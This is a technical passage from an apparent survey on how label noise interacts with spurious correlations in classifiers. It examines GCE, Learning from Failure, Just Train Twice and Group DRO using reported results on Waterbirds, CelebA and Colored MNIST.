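### What the argument assumes

These calculations concern gradients and probabilities, not accuracy. A model that uses only the background misclassifies every minority example whether it gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 or 0.00005. Sharpening therefore lowers accuracy only if the weak gradients keep the network from learning a core feature it would have learned under cross-entropy.

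The calculations also assume that the model learns the spurious feature first. If it learns to recognise the bird early, the downweighting works as intended. Suppose the model gives the mallard's label a probability of 0.6 and the sparrow's 0.02. The mallard keeps 70% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy, while the sparrow keeps 6%.

Whether a network learns the spurious feature first depends on how easy that feature is to learn. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) showed this by swapping the target and spurious features in a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, where 99% of the images paired each digit with its usual colour. Networks trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3% on a test set without this correlation, compared with 96.4% after training on data without it. For networks trained to recognise the colour, with the digit now the spurious feature,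 the scores were 99.97% and 100%. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it substantially reduced accuracy only when the spurious feature was the easier one to learn.

They found the same asymmetry on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each class of object usually appears with one type of image damage, such as fog or pixelation. The correlation reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 22.7% for classifying objects, but only from 99.6% to 98.3% for classifying damage. When the model was trained on objects, the harder task, the loss on majority examples quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on minority examples rose before it began to fall. When the spurious feature was the harder one to learn, the two losses were almost indistinguishable throughout training.

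Medical images give a less artificial comparison. In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a training set with 5,000 pneumonia cases and 500 healthy cases from one collection, and 5,000 healthy cases and 500 pneumonia cases from another. The source of an image was therefore a spurious feature. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random pneumonia patient above a random healthy one. An ordinary classifier reached 96.5% on majority patients and 31.2% on minority patients, well below the 50% of random guessing.

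They also trained classifiers to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature. In one of these training sets, 11% of patients went against the correlation, close to the 9% in the pneumonia data. Yet the ordinary classifier reached an AUC of 77.2% on minority patients, compared with 89.4% on majority patients. The discount would affect minority patients much less here, because the classifier already ranks most of them correctly. The frequency r therefore does not determine how strongly a real network relies on a spurious feature.

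Pretraining can weaken the argument by providing core features from the start, but not always. In the chest X-ray experiments, Luo and colleagues kept a pretrained network's weights fixed and trained only three new layers on top, and the classifier still relied heavily on the source of the image. On CelebA, Nam and colleagues also started from pretrained weights, but their ordinary network's accuracy in classifying hair colour averaged only 52.5% across the minority groups that go against the correlation.

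### Training a biased model on purpose

Some of the best evidence that GCE strengthens a spurious feature comes from researchers who use it for that purpose. Nam and colleagues' method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks at the same time. One is a helper that minimises GCE with q = 0.7, which should make it rely on the easier, spurious feature. The other is the main network, which minimises cross-entropy with a weight on each example of

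W = ℓ_B/(ℓ_B + ℓ_D),

where ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the cross-entropy losses of the helper and the main network on that example.

Suppose the helper gives a minority example's label a probability of 0.01 and the main network gives it 0.5. The example's weight is 4.61/(4.61 + 0.69) = 0.87. For a majority example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, the weight is 0.09. The main network therefore learns mostly from examples the helper fails on, without anyone having to label the groups. The method relies on the spurious feature being the easier one to learn, so Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, place it among methods that are based on an educated guess about the bias and offer no guarantee.

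Nam and colleagues tested how much GCE contributes by training the helper with cross-entropy instead. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, report figures that allow the same comparison on other datasets. BFFHQ consists of face photographs in which the task is to recognise age and gender is the spurious feature. In Dogs & Cats, the spurious feature is the animal's colour. In every case below, about 1% of the training examples go against the correlation and nobody has added wrong labels. The scores are the main network's accuracy on test sets without the training correlation:

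| Experiment | ERM, no helper | Cross-entropy helper | GCE helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues, Colored MNIST | 50.3% | 49.9% | 74.0% |
| Nam and colleagues, Corrupted CIFAR-10, first set of corruptions | 22.7% | 25.2% | 41.4% |
| Nam and colleagues, Corrupted CIFAR-10, second set | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, Colored MNIST | 51.1% | 58.5% | 76.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, BFFHQ | 61.0% | 62.1% | 69.2% |
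| Lee and colleagues, Dogs & Cats | 48.1% | 53.1% | 71.7% |

The GCE helper is better in all six experiments, by 7 to 24 points. This shows that the two losses produce different helpers, but not that the GCE helper makes more mistakes on minority examples. Sharper probabilities could improve the weights without changing any predictions. For example, suppose two helpers see only a spurious feature with r = 0.95, and the main network gives minority labels a probability of 0.5 and majority labels 0.9. The cross-entropy helper then produces weights of 0.81 for minority examples and 0.33 for majority examples, while the GCE helper produces 0.93 and 0.0005. Both helpers misclassify the same examples, but only the GCE helper nearly removes majority examples from the main network's training.

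The helper's accuracy is more direct evidence. Nam and colleagues' learning curves show that networks trained with either loss classified all the majority examples correctly. On minority examples, the cross-entropy network was right about half the time, while the GCE helper was close to random guessing. The network therefore learned part of the core feature with cross-entropy, but little of it with GCE. This matches the prediction from vanishing gradients, at least when colour is easy to learn, the minority is 1% of the data and the labels are clean.

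Lee and colleagues' measurements show how much the effect varies. They report the GCE helper's accuracy at the end of training, which can be set beside the best accuracy that ERM reached at any point. BAR, the fourth dataset, consists of photographs of six actions, such as climbing and diving, with the location as the spurious feature:

| Dataset | Starting weights | GCE helper, last epoch | ERM, best epoch |
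|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | random | 15.0% | 51.1% |
| Dogs & Cats | random | 36.3% | 48.1% |
| BFFHQ | random | 55.8% | 61.0% |
| BAR | pretrained | 69.1% | 70.6% |

The gaps probably overstate the harm from GCE, because the comparison takes each ERM network at its best point in training. The gap is 36 points on Colored MNIST but only 5 on BFFHQ and less than 2 on BAR. A model that used only colour would score about 10% on Colored MNIST, so the helper there had learned little besides colour. The Dogs & Cats and BFFHQ test sets contain only minority examples, so a model that used only the spurious feature would score zero on them. The BFFHQ helper classified more than half of its test examples correctly, even though GCE had given minority examples less weight throughout training.

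Two differences may explain why Colored MNIST is so extreme. Its ten classes make each wrong combination very rare, since the 1% of exceptions for each colour is spread over nine digits. By the sharpening formula, a model that used only colour would give each of these digits a probability of about one in seven billion. A digit's colour is also much simpler to detect than gender in a photograph of a face. The small gap on BAR fits the expectation that pretraining weakens the effect. The training set had just 14 minority images, so most of the accuracy probably came from pretrained features and from what the model learned about the actions themselves from majority images.

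Lee and colleagues think GCE amplifies bias too weakly. When they trained a helper with explicit labels for the spurious feature, it was more biased than the GCE helper, and the main network became more accurate. They concluded that even a 1% minority interferes with learning the spurious feature. In another experiment, they removed four fifths of the minority examples from the helper's training data and trained it with plain cross-entropy. The main network then reached 81.6% on Colored MNIST, 79.4% on BFFHQ and 79.2% on Dogs & Cats, 5 to 10 points higher than with a GCE helper trained on all the data. The minority examples that GCE discounts must therefore still have had some influence on the helper.

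That experiment required knowing which examples were in the minority. To find them without group labels, Lee and colleagues trained five networks with GCE for only 1,000 iterations each, compared with 50,000 in the main stage. They discarded an example from the helper's data if at least three of the five networks assigned its label a probability below 0.99. This removed about 99% of the minority examples from Colored MNIST and 76% from BFFHQ, but only about half from BAR, where the networks were pretrained. Training the five networks with GCE instead of cross-entropy raised the main network's final accuracy from 71.8% to 81.5% on Dogs & Cats and from 70.9% to 75.1% on BFFHQ. On BAR it rose only from 72.5% to 73.4%, within the variation between runs.

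Luo and colleagues looked for the same effect in their pneumonia data and found that, under GCE, the loss on majority patients fell quickly while the loss on minority patients stayed much higher. This extends the evidence to real medical images with pretrained features. However, the curves show loss rather than accuracy, so part of the gap could reflect more confident errors on patients that the ordinary model also misclassified. They also warn that a biased model can still memorise the right answers for minority patients, so their method can run for several rounds, each training a new helper on labels derived from the previous helper's predictions. They used two rounds for the pneumothorax data and one for pneumonia.

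Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also train a helper with GCE in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, using q = 0.8 on Waterbirds and 0.7 on their other datasets. They use the helper's predictions as estimates of the spurious feature's value, such as the background behind a bird, to correct the logits of a second network. They say they use GCE to bias the helper toward majority examples, but they do not compare it with a helper trained with cross-entropy.

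All of this is indirect evidence about GCE as people normally use it. A helper is useful only if it fails on the minority, so researchers have no reason to adjust q, the learning rate or the stopping point to prevent that failure. Someone training a classifier for noisy labels would adjust them to improve accuracy, although average validation accuracy may not reflect accuracy on the smallest groups. The benchmarks also make the effect more likely, because their minorities are around 1% and their spurious features are easy to learn. Most importantly, the helper experiments use clean labels. With noisy labels, a network trained with cross-entropy may memorise the errors and lose accuracy, so GCE could be more accurate even on minority examples if it prevents enough of that memorisation.

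### Denoising methods that discard the minority

Ahn and Yun ran four denoising methods on data with both noisy labels and spurious correlations, then counted the mislabelled majority examples and correctly labelled minority examples that each method kept. Co-teaching trains two networks that select low-loss examples for each other. DivideMix treats examples with suspicious losses as unlabelled, while a variant called f-DivideMix selects examples using their internal features. AUM ranks examples by how far the given label's score exceeds the other labels' scores during training.

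The data initially contained almost 5,000 mislabelled majority examples. Nearly all the methods reduced this number to almost zero, which is excellent by the usual standard for denoising, but they also removed many of the correctly labelled minority examples.

Ahn and Yun then repeated the test after multiplying the loss of every minority example by 50, whether its label was right or wrong. The methods still removed the wrong labels, but now they kept the correct minority examples. The sharpening formula suggests that the weighting helped by making the spurious feature less predictive. If minority examples make up 1% of the data, a weight of 50 raises their share of the total weight to about 34%. A spurious feature that predicted the label correctly 99% of the time then does so for only 66% of the weighted data, so learning the core feature reduces the network's loss much more. After the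 network learns it, correctly labelled minority examples no longer have high losses.

The remedy is not practical in this form, because it requires knowing which examples are in the minority. The test also covers methods that remove examples or treat them as unlabelled, whereas GCE only reduces their influence. It counts examples but does not measure the accuracy lost with them. Still, the test shows that the confusion between rare and wrong examples is not limited to one loss function, and that it depends on how much weight the minority has when denoising begins.

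Ahn and Yun's method, DENEB, follows from this result. It first estimates which examples are likely to be in the minority, without using their given labels, and samples them more often. It then trains the final network with a denoising method. Of those they tried, GCE worked best. GCE is used elsewhere to make a helper ignore the minority, but it can be useful against wrong labels once minority examples are common enough in the training batches.

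## How wrong labels push a model towards the spurious feature

Cross-entropy leaves the mallard almost its full pull, so it may look like the safe choice for rare groups. But wrong labels harm those groups under cross-entropy too, partly through sheer numbers. The table extends the earlier count for Waterbirds to more rates of symmetric noise and to CelebA, where the equivalent comparison is between non-blond men with the label "blond" and blond men whose label is right:

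| Noise rate | Landbirds on land, labelled "waterbird" | Waterbirds on land, labelled correctly | Non-blond men, labelled "blond" | Blond men, labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 56 | 0 | 1,387 |
| 10% | 350 | 50 | 6,687 | 1,248 |
| 20% | 700 | 45 | 13,375 | 1,110 |
| 30% | 1,049 | 39 | 20,062 | 971 |

The noise flips few of the minority's own labels, but mislabelled majority examples far outnumber the correctly labelled minority ones. In the clean data, every land photograph labelled "waterbird" shows a waterbird, so a model can fit all of these labels by learning to recognise the bird. At 10% noise only one in eight of them shows a waterbird, and at 30% only one in 28. The model can fit the rest only by memorising them. Among water photographs labelled "landbird", wrong labels outnumber correct ones only once the noise rate passes about 15%, because there are 184 landbirds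 on water and only 1,057 waterbirds on water.

The bird still predicts the training labels better than the background does. At 10% noise, a classifier that recognises every bird agrees with 90% of the training labels, and one that uses only the background agrees with 86%. With unlimited data, training with cross-entropy would still recover the true classes, so the harm that *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) studies occurs only when the training set is limited and the model is large enough to memorise it.

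### The cost of memorising exceptions

Qiao and Low analyse a linear classifier whose inputs have three parts. The core features perfectly separate the two classes when the labels have no noise. The spurious features agree with the true label in a fraction γ of the training examples. The nuisance features are random numbers unrelated to the label. They distinguish each example from the others and far outnumber the examples, so the classifier can use them to fit any label, right or wrong.

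Two classifiers can both fit every training label, one by using the core features and memorising the examples those features misclassify, and the other by doing the same with the spurious features. Both have a training loss near zero, so which one the model favours depends on gradient descent. When some linear classifier fits all the labels, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges towards the direction with the widest margin, which is also the direction of the classifier with the smallest squared weights, ‖w‖², for a given margin.

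For each classifier, ‖w‖² is roughly the squared weight on its main features plus the squared weight it needs for memorising. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so memorising one example barely affects the rest. Each memorised example therefore adds about the same amount, C, to ‖w‖², and the comparison depends on how many exceptions each classifier has to memorise.

With n examples, the core classifier has to memorise the wrong labels, nη of them. The spurious classifier has to memorise the correctly labelled minority examples, n(1 − γ)(1 − η), and the mislabelled majority examples, nγη. It gets the mislabelled minority examples for free, since with two classes their wrong labels agree with the spurious feature. Subtracting one share from the other gives

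(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη − η = (1 − γ)(1 − η) − (1 − γ)η = (1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

If A_core and A_spu are the squared weights on the two kinds of main feature, the spurious classifier has the smaller total when

A_core − A_spu ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

Noise shrinks the right-hand side, which makes the condition easier to meet. A stronger spurious correlation has the same effect. For a dataset the size of Waterbirds, with n = 4,795 and γ = 0.95, the counts are:

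| Noise rate | Core classifier memorises | Spurious classifier memorises | Core classifier's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| 10% | 479 | 671 | 192 |
| 20% | 959 | 1,103 | 144 |
| 30% | 1,438 | 1,534 | 96 |

Suppose using the core features requires extra weight equivalent to memorising 150 examples. The core classifier then has smaller weights than the spurious classifier at 10% noise, but larger weights at 20%.

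The idea of counting memorised examples comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). In that paper, the core feature was unreliable, so a model that used it had to memorise a constant fraction of the whole training set. A model that used the spurious feature had to memorise only the minority. Qiao and Low replace the unreliable feature with unreliable labels.

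They assume that A_core is at least as large as A_spu, because core features are usually more complex. They also assume that training reaches a solution based on the spurious features first. There is less theory for nonlinear models. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the spurious feature dominates in one such setting when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

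The theorem compares only the two extremes, the purely core classifier and the purely spurious one. Qiao and Low point out that a classifier using the spurious features and part of the core features would have smaller weights than the purely spurious one. The theorem therefore gives a reason why gradient descent would move away from the purely core solution, but it does not predict how far, or how many minority examples the final model will misclassify.

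### A simulation, and the effect of more data

To test the argument, Qiao and Low generated 1,000 examples, each with 3,000 nuisance features. Only 10 examples, the minority, went against the spurious correlation (γ = 0.99). The core and spurious features had the same number of dimensions and spread. Without label noise, logistic regression classified new minority examples almost perfectly. As they added noise, the error rose much more on the minority than on the majority, and the decision boundary tilted towards the spurious feature. Mixing all the features with a random projection made little difference.

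They also trained the two extreme classifiers separately. The core classifier had the smaller weights when the labels were clean, but the spurious classifier usually did when they were noisy. This is a little surprising, because the two kinds of feature had the same form, so neither should have needed more weight. The gap between A_core and A_spu presumably arose because the classifiers had different exceptions to fit.

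According to the inequality, more data should help. The core classifier's advantage is proportional to n, so at 10% noise, ten times as many photographs would raise it to about 1,920 memorised examples, while the extra weight for using the core features need not grow. In the simulation, all test errors fell as Qiao and Low added examples, despite the noise.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found the reverse in a different simulation. Their data had one useful feature and 299 nuisance features. With label noise, larger training sets raised accuracy on data like the training data but lowered it on shifted data. The results probably differ because the two simulations change different things at test time. Sanyal and colleagues shift the nuisance features themselves, so any weight the model has placed on them to memorise labels lowers accuracy, and at a fixed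 noise rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. Qiao and Low's simulation changes only the balance of the groups, which is closer to the situation on Waterbirds, although nuisance features are not neatly separated in real photographs.

### Colored MNIST

Qiao and Low next trained small convolutional networks on Colored MNIST. They compared ERM with two methods that use the dataset's division into two training sets. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty when rescaling the model's logits would lower the loss in either set, and V-REx penalises differences in average loss between the sets. The table shows test accuracy and, for ERM and IRM, the share of wrong training labels that the network reproduced:

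| Noise rate | ERM accuracy | IRM accuracy | V-REx accuracy | Wrong labels reproduced, ERM | Wrong labels reproduced, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 96.7% | – | – |
| 5% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 26.6% | 16.6% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 86.5% | 84.1% | 31.7% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 63.1% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 53.7% | 32.0% |
| 25% | 39.5% | 73.2% | 57.8% | 74.5% | 26.8% |

ERM performed well despite the spurious correlation when the labels were clean, but its accuracy was almost 58 points lower at 25% label noise. The networks that reproduced fewer wrong labels were generally more accurate. When Qiao and Low trained for four times as long at 25% noise, ERM memorised most of the wrong labels, but IRM and V-REx still did not.

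Memorisation may not explain the whole drop. Qiao and Low say that colour alone gives 85% training accuracy. If they matched the colour to the noisy label, as is usual for this dataset, colour predicts the training labels better than shape once the noise rate exceeds 15%. Training would then favour colour even with unlimited data, which is a different problem from the one in the theorem. The network would also reproduce most of the wrong labels from colour alone, without memorising any individual digit.

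IRM also resists noise differently from GCE. Qiao and Low show that, for a single example, IRM's gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on the logit. With a penalty weight of 100, their formula makes this factor negative while the label's probability is between about 0.50 and 0.78, so training pushes the probability back down. They suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can raise the probability past this range. Below 0.50, the factor is greater than 1 and increases the example's influence on training, whereas GCE reduces the influence of exactly those examples. IRM's success on Colored MNIST is therefore only indirect evidence for GCE.

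### Photographs of birds and faces

The advantage did not carry over reliably to real images. Qiao and Low used a pretrained network and prepared two versions of each dataset. In the first, each of the four groups was a separate training environment. In the second, marked with a plus sign, there were two environments, each with half of every majority group, and the minority examples were split one third to two thirds. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

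| Dataset | ERM, clean | ERM, 10% noise | V-REx, clean | V-REx, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 61.4% | 87.4% | 59.2% |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5% | 64.6% | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| CelebA | 88.1% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 60.2% |
| CelebA+ | 71.7% | 65.4% | 73.9% | 69.9% |

At 10% noise, V-REx beat ERM on the two plus versions and did worse on the other two. IRM scored below ERM on all four. At 25% noise, ERM's worst-group accuracy was between 49% and 55% on all four versions, roughly chance level.

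Unlike standard ERM, the ERM in this table draws the same number of examples from each environment at every step. On the first version of Waterbirds, waterbirds on land therefore make up a quarter of each batch, although they are only 1.2% of the data. This helps explain why its clean score is 86.7%, while Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% with standard ERM. All the methods also used group labels in the validation data to choose the best model and decide when to stop training. Neither the balanced sampling nor this use of the validation data is possible without group labels.

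These results show that noise greatly reduces accuracy, but not that it does so by making the model rely more on the background. If it did, accuracy should fall further in the worst group than in the others. Instead, ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 91.9% to 63.6% at 10% noise, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy narrowed from 5.2 points to 2.2. On Waterbirds+, the gap stayed at about 9 points. Choosing the model by its worst-group accuracy may have hidden some reliance on the background, since this favours models with similar accuracy in every group, even if that accuracy is low.

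The measure of memorisation is also hard to interpret here. ERM reproduced 33.4% of the wrong labels on Waterbirds at 10% noise, but with two classes, every mistake on a mislabelled photograph matches its wrong label. A model with 64% accuracy would therefore reproduce about 36% of the wrong labels without memorising anything.

Qiao and Low offer several reasons why noise resistance brought no consistent gain. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorise wrong labels. The spurious feature may also not be easier to learn than the core one. On CelebA, for example, a person's gender could be harder to recognise than blond hair. Finally, IRM and V-REx need environments whose spurious correlations clearly differ, but the difference is less than two percentage points in the plus versions, compared with ten in Colored MNIST.

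### How resisting noise could help minorities

If wrong labels erode the core classifier's advantage because it has to memorise them, a loss that doesn't fit them should restore some of that advantage. Suppose training ignored every wrong label and still fitted every correct one. The core classifier would then have nothing to memorise, and the spurious classifier would have to memorise only the correctly labelled minority examples. By the theorem's counts, the core classifier's advantage would rise from 192 examples to 216 at 10% noise, and from 96 to 168 at 30%. This is the best argument for using noise-robust losses on data with a spurious correlation, and it contradicts the argument from gradients.

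The advantage that the theorem gives to the core classifier depends on a loss that ignores *only* the wrong labels. If the loss also let the model leave the correctly labelled minority examples unfitted, the spurious classifier would not need to memorise any examples, and the advantage would disappear.

Some evidence suggests that it helps to stop training before the model has fitted every wrong label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks to recognise 30 kinds of object in satellite images, with the region of the world as a spurious feature and 50% label noise. Among networks that had fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on data like the training data had lower accuracy on the shifted test data. Among networks that had not fitted them all, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size, the two accuracies rose together, though less closely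 than on clean labels. After full memorisation, then, choosing the model with the best average score may mean choosing one of the worst for the shifted data. However, the networks compared differed in several ways, and none used a noise-robust loss.

Memorising *correct* minority labels can also do harm. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a linear model on clean labels, with a spurious feature that was easier to learn than the core feature and matched the label in 90% of examples. When the inputs contained only these two features, the model learned the spurious one first, then shifted to the core one to fit the minority examples, where the spurious feature was wrong. When each input also had its own random features, the model used them to memorise the minority examples and never made the shift, because its training loss was already near zero.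 On Waterbirds, they estimated how much the prediction for each training image depends on having that image in the training set, and found a stronger dependence for minority images under ERM.

A loss that discourages memorisation does not necessarily solve this problem. In the version without random features, the model turned to the core feature because minority examples continued to influence training under cross-entropy. GCE reduces both memorisation and this influence, so a minority example that the model has not memorised helps only if it still has enough influence for the model to learn the core feature.

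### Fitting wrong labels without harming the minority

Memorising wrong labels can be harmless. In a small regression experiment, Bayat and colleagues trained a model until it fitted every noisy target almost exactly. When the example-specific features were weak, the model's predictions spiked sharply at the training points but followed the true curve elsewhere. When those features were stronger, the model relied on them and learned the curve only partly.

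Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, prove a related result for groups. They study the *vector-scaling loss*, which for a label y of +1 or −1 and a model output f(x) is

ω_g log(1 + exp(−Δ_g · y · f(x) + ι_g)).

The weight ω_g, the multiplier Δ_g and the offset ι_g depend on the example's group, which here means whether the example follows the spurious correlation. Setting Δ_g roughly equal to the group's share of the data gives minority examples a smaller multiplier, so the classifier has to fit them with a larger margin. With shares of 95% and 5%, the minority's margin is 19 times the majority's. The offsets and weights balance the two groups' gradients early in training.

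Behnia and colleagues show that if the labels in this model are flipped with a small constant probability ξ, the worst-group error is at most ξ plus a term that can vanish as the number of dimensions grows. The classifier still fits every training label, including the wrong ones. The guarantee requires the multiplier. They prove that with offsets and weights alone, even without label noise, the worst-group error can stay above a fixed level when the groups are very unequal and the spurious feature is strong.

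The proof has demanding conditions. Training requires knowing which examples follow the correlation, the core signal must be at least as strong as the spurious one, and the noise rate must be below a constant that the proof does not specify. The number of dimensions must exceed a multiple of n² log n, where n is the number of training examples. For 4,795 examples, n² log n is about 195 million. Behnia and colleagues suspect that a weaker requirement would be enough. Their simulation, with 200 training examples, compares the losses but reports no label noise, so only the proof supports the claimed tolerance of wrong labels.

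## Why upweighting high-loss examples fails under label noise

Behnia and colleagues' guarantee requires group labels, which are expensive to collect for a large dataset, so high-loss upweighting uses a model's errors as a substitute. This can help minority groups a great deal when the labels are clean, but with noisy labels it can do worse than ordinary training, and sometimes much worse than guessing.

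### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues designed Just Train Twice (JTT) for datasets that have group labels for a small validation set at most. JTT trains one network, then trains a second with the first one's errors repeated. It counts an example as an error if the prediction differs from the *given* label, even when that label is wrong. JTT therefore repeats the sparrow labelled "waterbird" along with the mallard.

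Oh and colleagues tested JTT and Learning from Failure (LfF), the two-network method of Nam and colleagues, under symmetric noise. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds | LfF | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
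| CelebA | ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA | JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA | LfF | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

A two-class classifier that guesses at random would score 50% in every group, so JTT's 2.7% means that the second network had learned something systematically wrong. The number of copies suggests what it was. Oh and colleagues added each misclassified image 50 times, so it counted 51 times in all. Suppose the first network uses only the background, so it misclassifies every image whose label contradicts the background. The next table shows how well two simple rules would fit the enlarged Waterbirds training set, alongside JTT's measured average accuracy:

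| Noise rate | Wrong labels among the copied images | Labels that match the bird | Labels that contradict the background | JTT average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 73% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 68% | 39% | 89% | 67.0% |
| 20% | 83% | 22% | 94% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 89% | 14% | 96% | 10.7% |

With label noise, the second network can fit most of its training set by predicting "waterbird" for land backgrounds and "landbird" for water backgrounds. This reversed rule would classify every minority image correctly and every majority image incorrectly, giving a worst-group accuracy of zero and an average accuracy of about 5% at the training proportions. JTT's scores at 20% and 30% noise are close to that. Oh and colleagues saw the same reversal in a small synthetic experiment, where JTT's decision boundary fit the five minority examples rather than the thousand majority ones.

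Making fewer copies of the misclassified images would reduce the effect, but the method relies on those copies to give the minority more weight. Suppose each misclassified image counts w times and a fraction η of the labels are wrong. On majority images, wrong labels then outweigh right ones once wη exceeds 1 − η. With w = 51, that happens at about 2% noise. To prevent it, w must stay below 9 at 10% noise and below 2.3 at 30% noise. But giving the Waterbirds minority as much total weight as the majority takes a w of about 19.

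A better first network doesn't solve the problem. If it recognised every bird, the only examples counted as errors would be mislabelled ones. Oh and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with many independent, informative features. Their classifier almost always identifies the true class, so few correctly labelled examples have a high loss. If a fraction η of all labels are wrong, then among the fraction θ of examples with the highest loss, the proportion mislabelled is at least min(1, η/θ), minus a term that vanishes as the number of features grows. At 10% noise, almost all of the top 5% would be mislabelled, as would at least about half of the top 20%.

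Training the first network for longer doesn't help either. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that JTT can fail if the first network overfits, because a network that has memorised its training labels misclassifies few examples for JTT to upweight. The first stage has to stop before the network memorises the minority examples, when it has probably not memorised many of the wrong labels either.

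The calculation is too crude for CelebA. It predicts a collapse at 10% noise there too, but JTT was still 27 points above ERM. At 20% noise, the standard deviation between runs was 36 points, so some runs probably collapsed while others kept much of their accuracy.

### Learning from Failure

LfF computes its weight, ℓ_B/(ℓ_B + ℓ_D), without group labels, but both the helper's loss ℓ_B and the main network's loss ℓ_D depend on the given label. Suppose the helper follows the background and gives the label it suggests a probability of 0.999, while the main network recognises the bird and gives the true class 0.9. A correctly labelled majority image then gets a weight of 0.009, and a mislabelled one gets 0.75. If only 10% of majority images are mislabelled, their total weight is still about nine times that of the other 90%. Training then pushes the main network away from what it had learned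 about birds.

Unlike JTT, which doesn't change its list of errors after the first stage, LfF recalculates its weights throughout training. As the main network fits the wrong labels, its loss ℓ_D falls on the mislabelled images and their weights rise further. This could explain why LfF's average accuracy on CelebA also fell, from 87.1% to 21.7%, at 10% noise.

On Waterbirds, however, LfF scored higher than ERM at every noise rate. Part of the reason may be that LfF had little effect there. With clean labels, it gained only 2 points over ERM on Waterbirds, compared with 30 on CelebA. Oh and colleagues allowed up to 300 passes through the 4,795 Waterbirds images, but at most 50 through the 162,770 CelebA images. A helper that memorises the small dataset has a low loss on both minority and mislabelled examples, so LfF upweights neither. This is a conjecture, since the reported scores do not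 include the weights.

Oh and colleagues also list q = 0.001 for the helper's GCE loss, where Nam and colleagues used 0.7. At 0.001, GCE is practically cross-entropy, which should make the helper less biased. This makes the experiment a weaker test of LfF as originally designed, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two datasets, because they list the same value for both.

Ahn and Yun tested LfF and a later method with the same weight formula on Colored MNIST, and JTT on Waterbirds. They used the settings in each method's official code and changed only the labels. As noise increased, all three methods came to perform worse than ordinary training because the weights of mislabelled majority examples overlapped with those of correctly labelled minority examples, as histograms showed. When Ahn and Yun instead weighted examples by the uncertainty of the model's prediction, which does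 not depend on the given label, the method continued to outperform ordinary training.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, does not have to guess which examples belong to the minority. It looks for the parameters that minimise the highest average loss of any group:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓᵢ(θ),

where n_g is the number of examples in group g. During training, the algorithm raises the weights of groups with high loss. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, notes two costs. Every training example needs a group label, and the method can overfit small groups unless the regularisation is strong.

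Jo and colleagues measured its worst-group accuracy under symmetric noise, together with that of automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a method based on the loss of individual examples:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
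| CelebA | AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 69.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% | 50.1% |
| CivilComments | AFR | 66.2% | 64.6% | 65.4% | 63.3% |

Group DRO lost more than 34 points on both image datasets. Wrong labels cause this drop in different ways depending on whether the groups come from the true labels or the given ones.

If the groups are defined by the true labels, each group contains its own wrong labels, which raise its loss. A two-class model that recognises every bird but cannot tell which labels are wrong has a cross-entropy of at least 0.33 at 10% noise and 0.61 at 30%. When every group has the same noise rate, this adds the same amount to each group's loss and need not change the weights. But the actual rate in a small group varies by chance. For example, 10% noise could easily mislabel three or eight of the 56 waterbirds on land. Group DRO then gives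 more weight to the group with more wrong labels, because they raise its loss by an amount that better bird recognition cannot remove.

A large network can remove that loss by memorising the labels. If the four groups have equal total weight, each waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land. At 30% noise, about 17 of the 56 waterbirds on land have wrong labels, and together they have as much influence as the roughly 1,000 mislabelled landbirds on land. Once the network has memorised every group's labels, the training losses are all near zero, so the group weights can no longer push it to rely on the bird.

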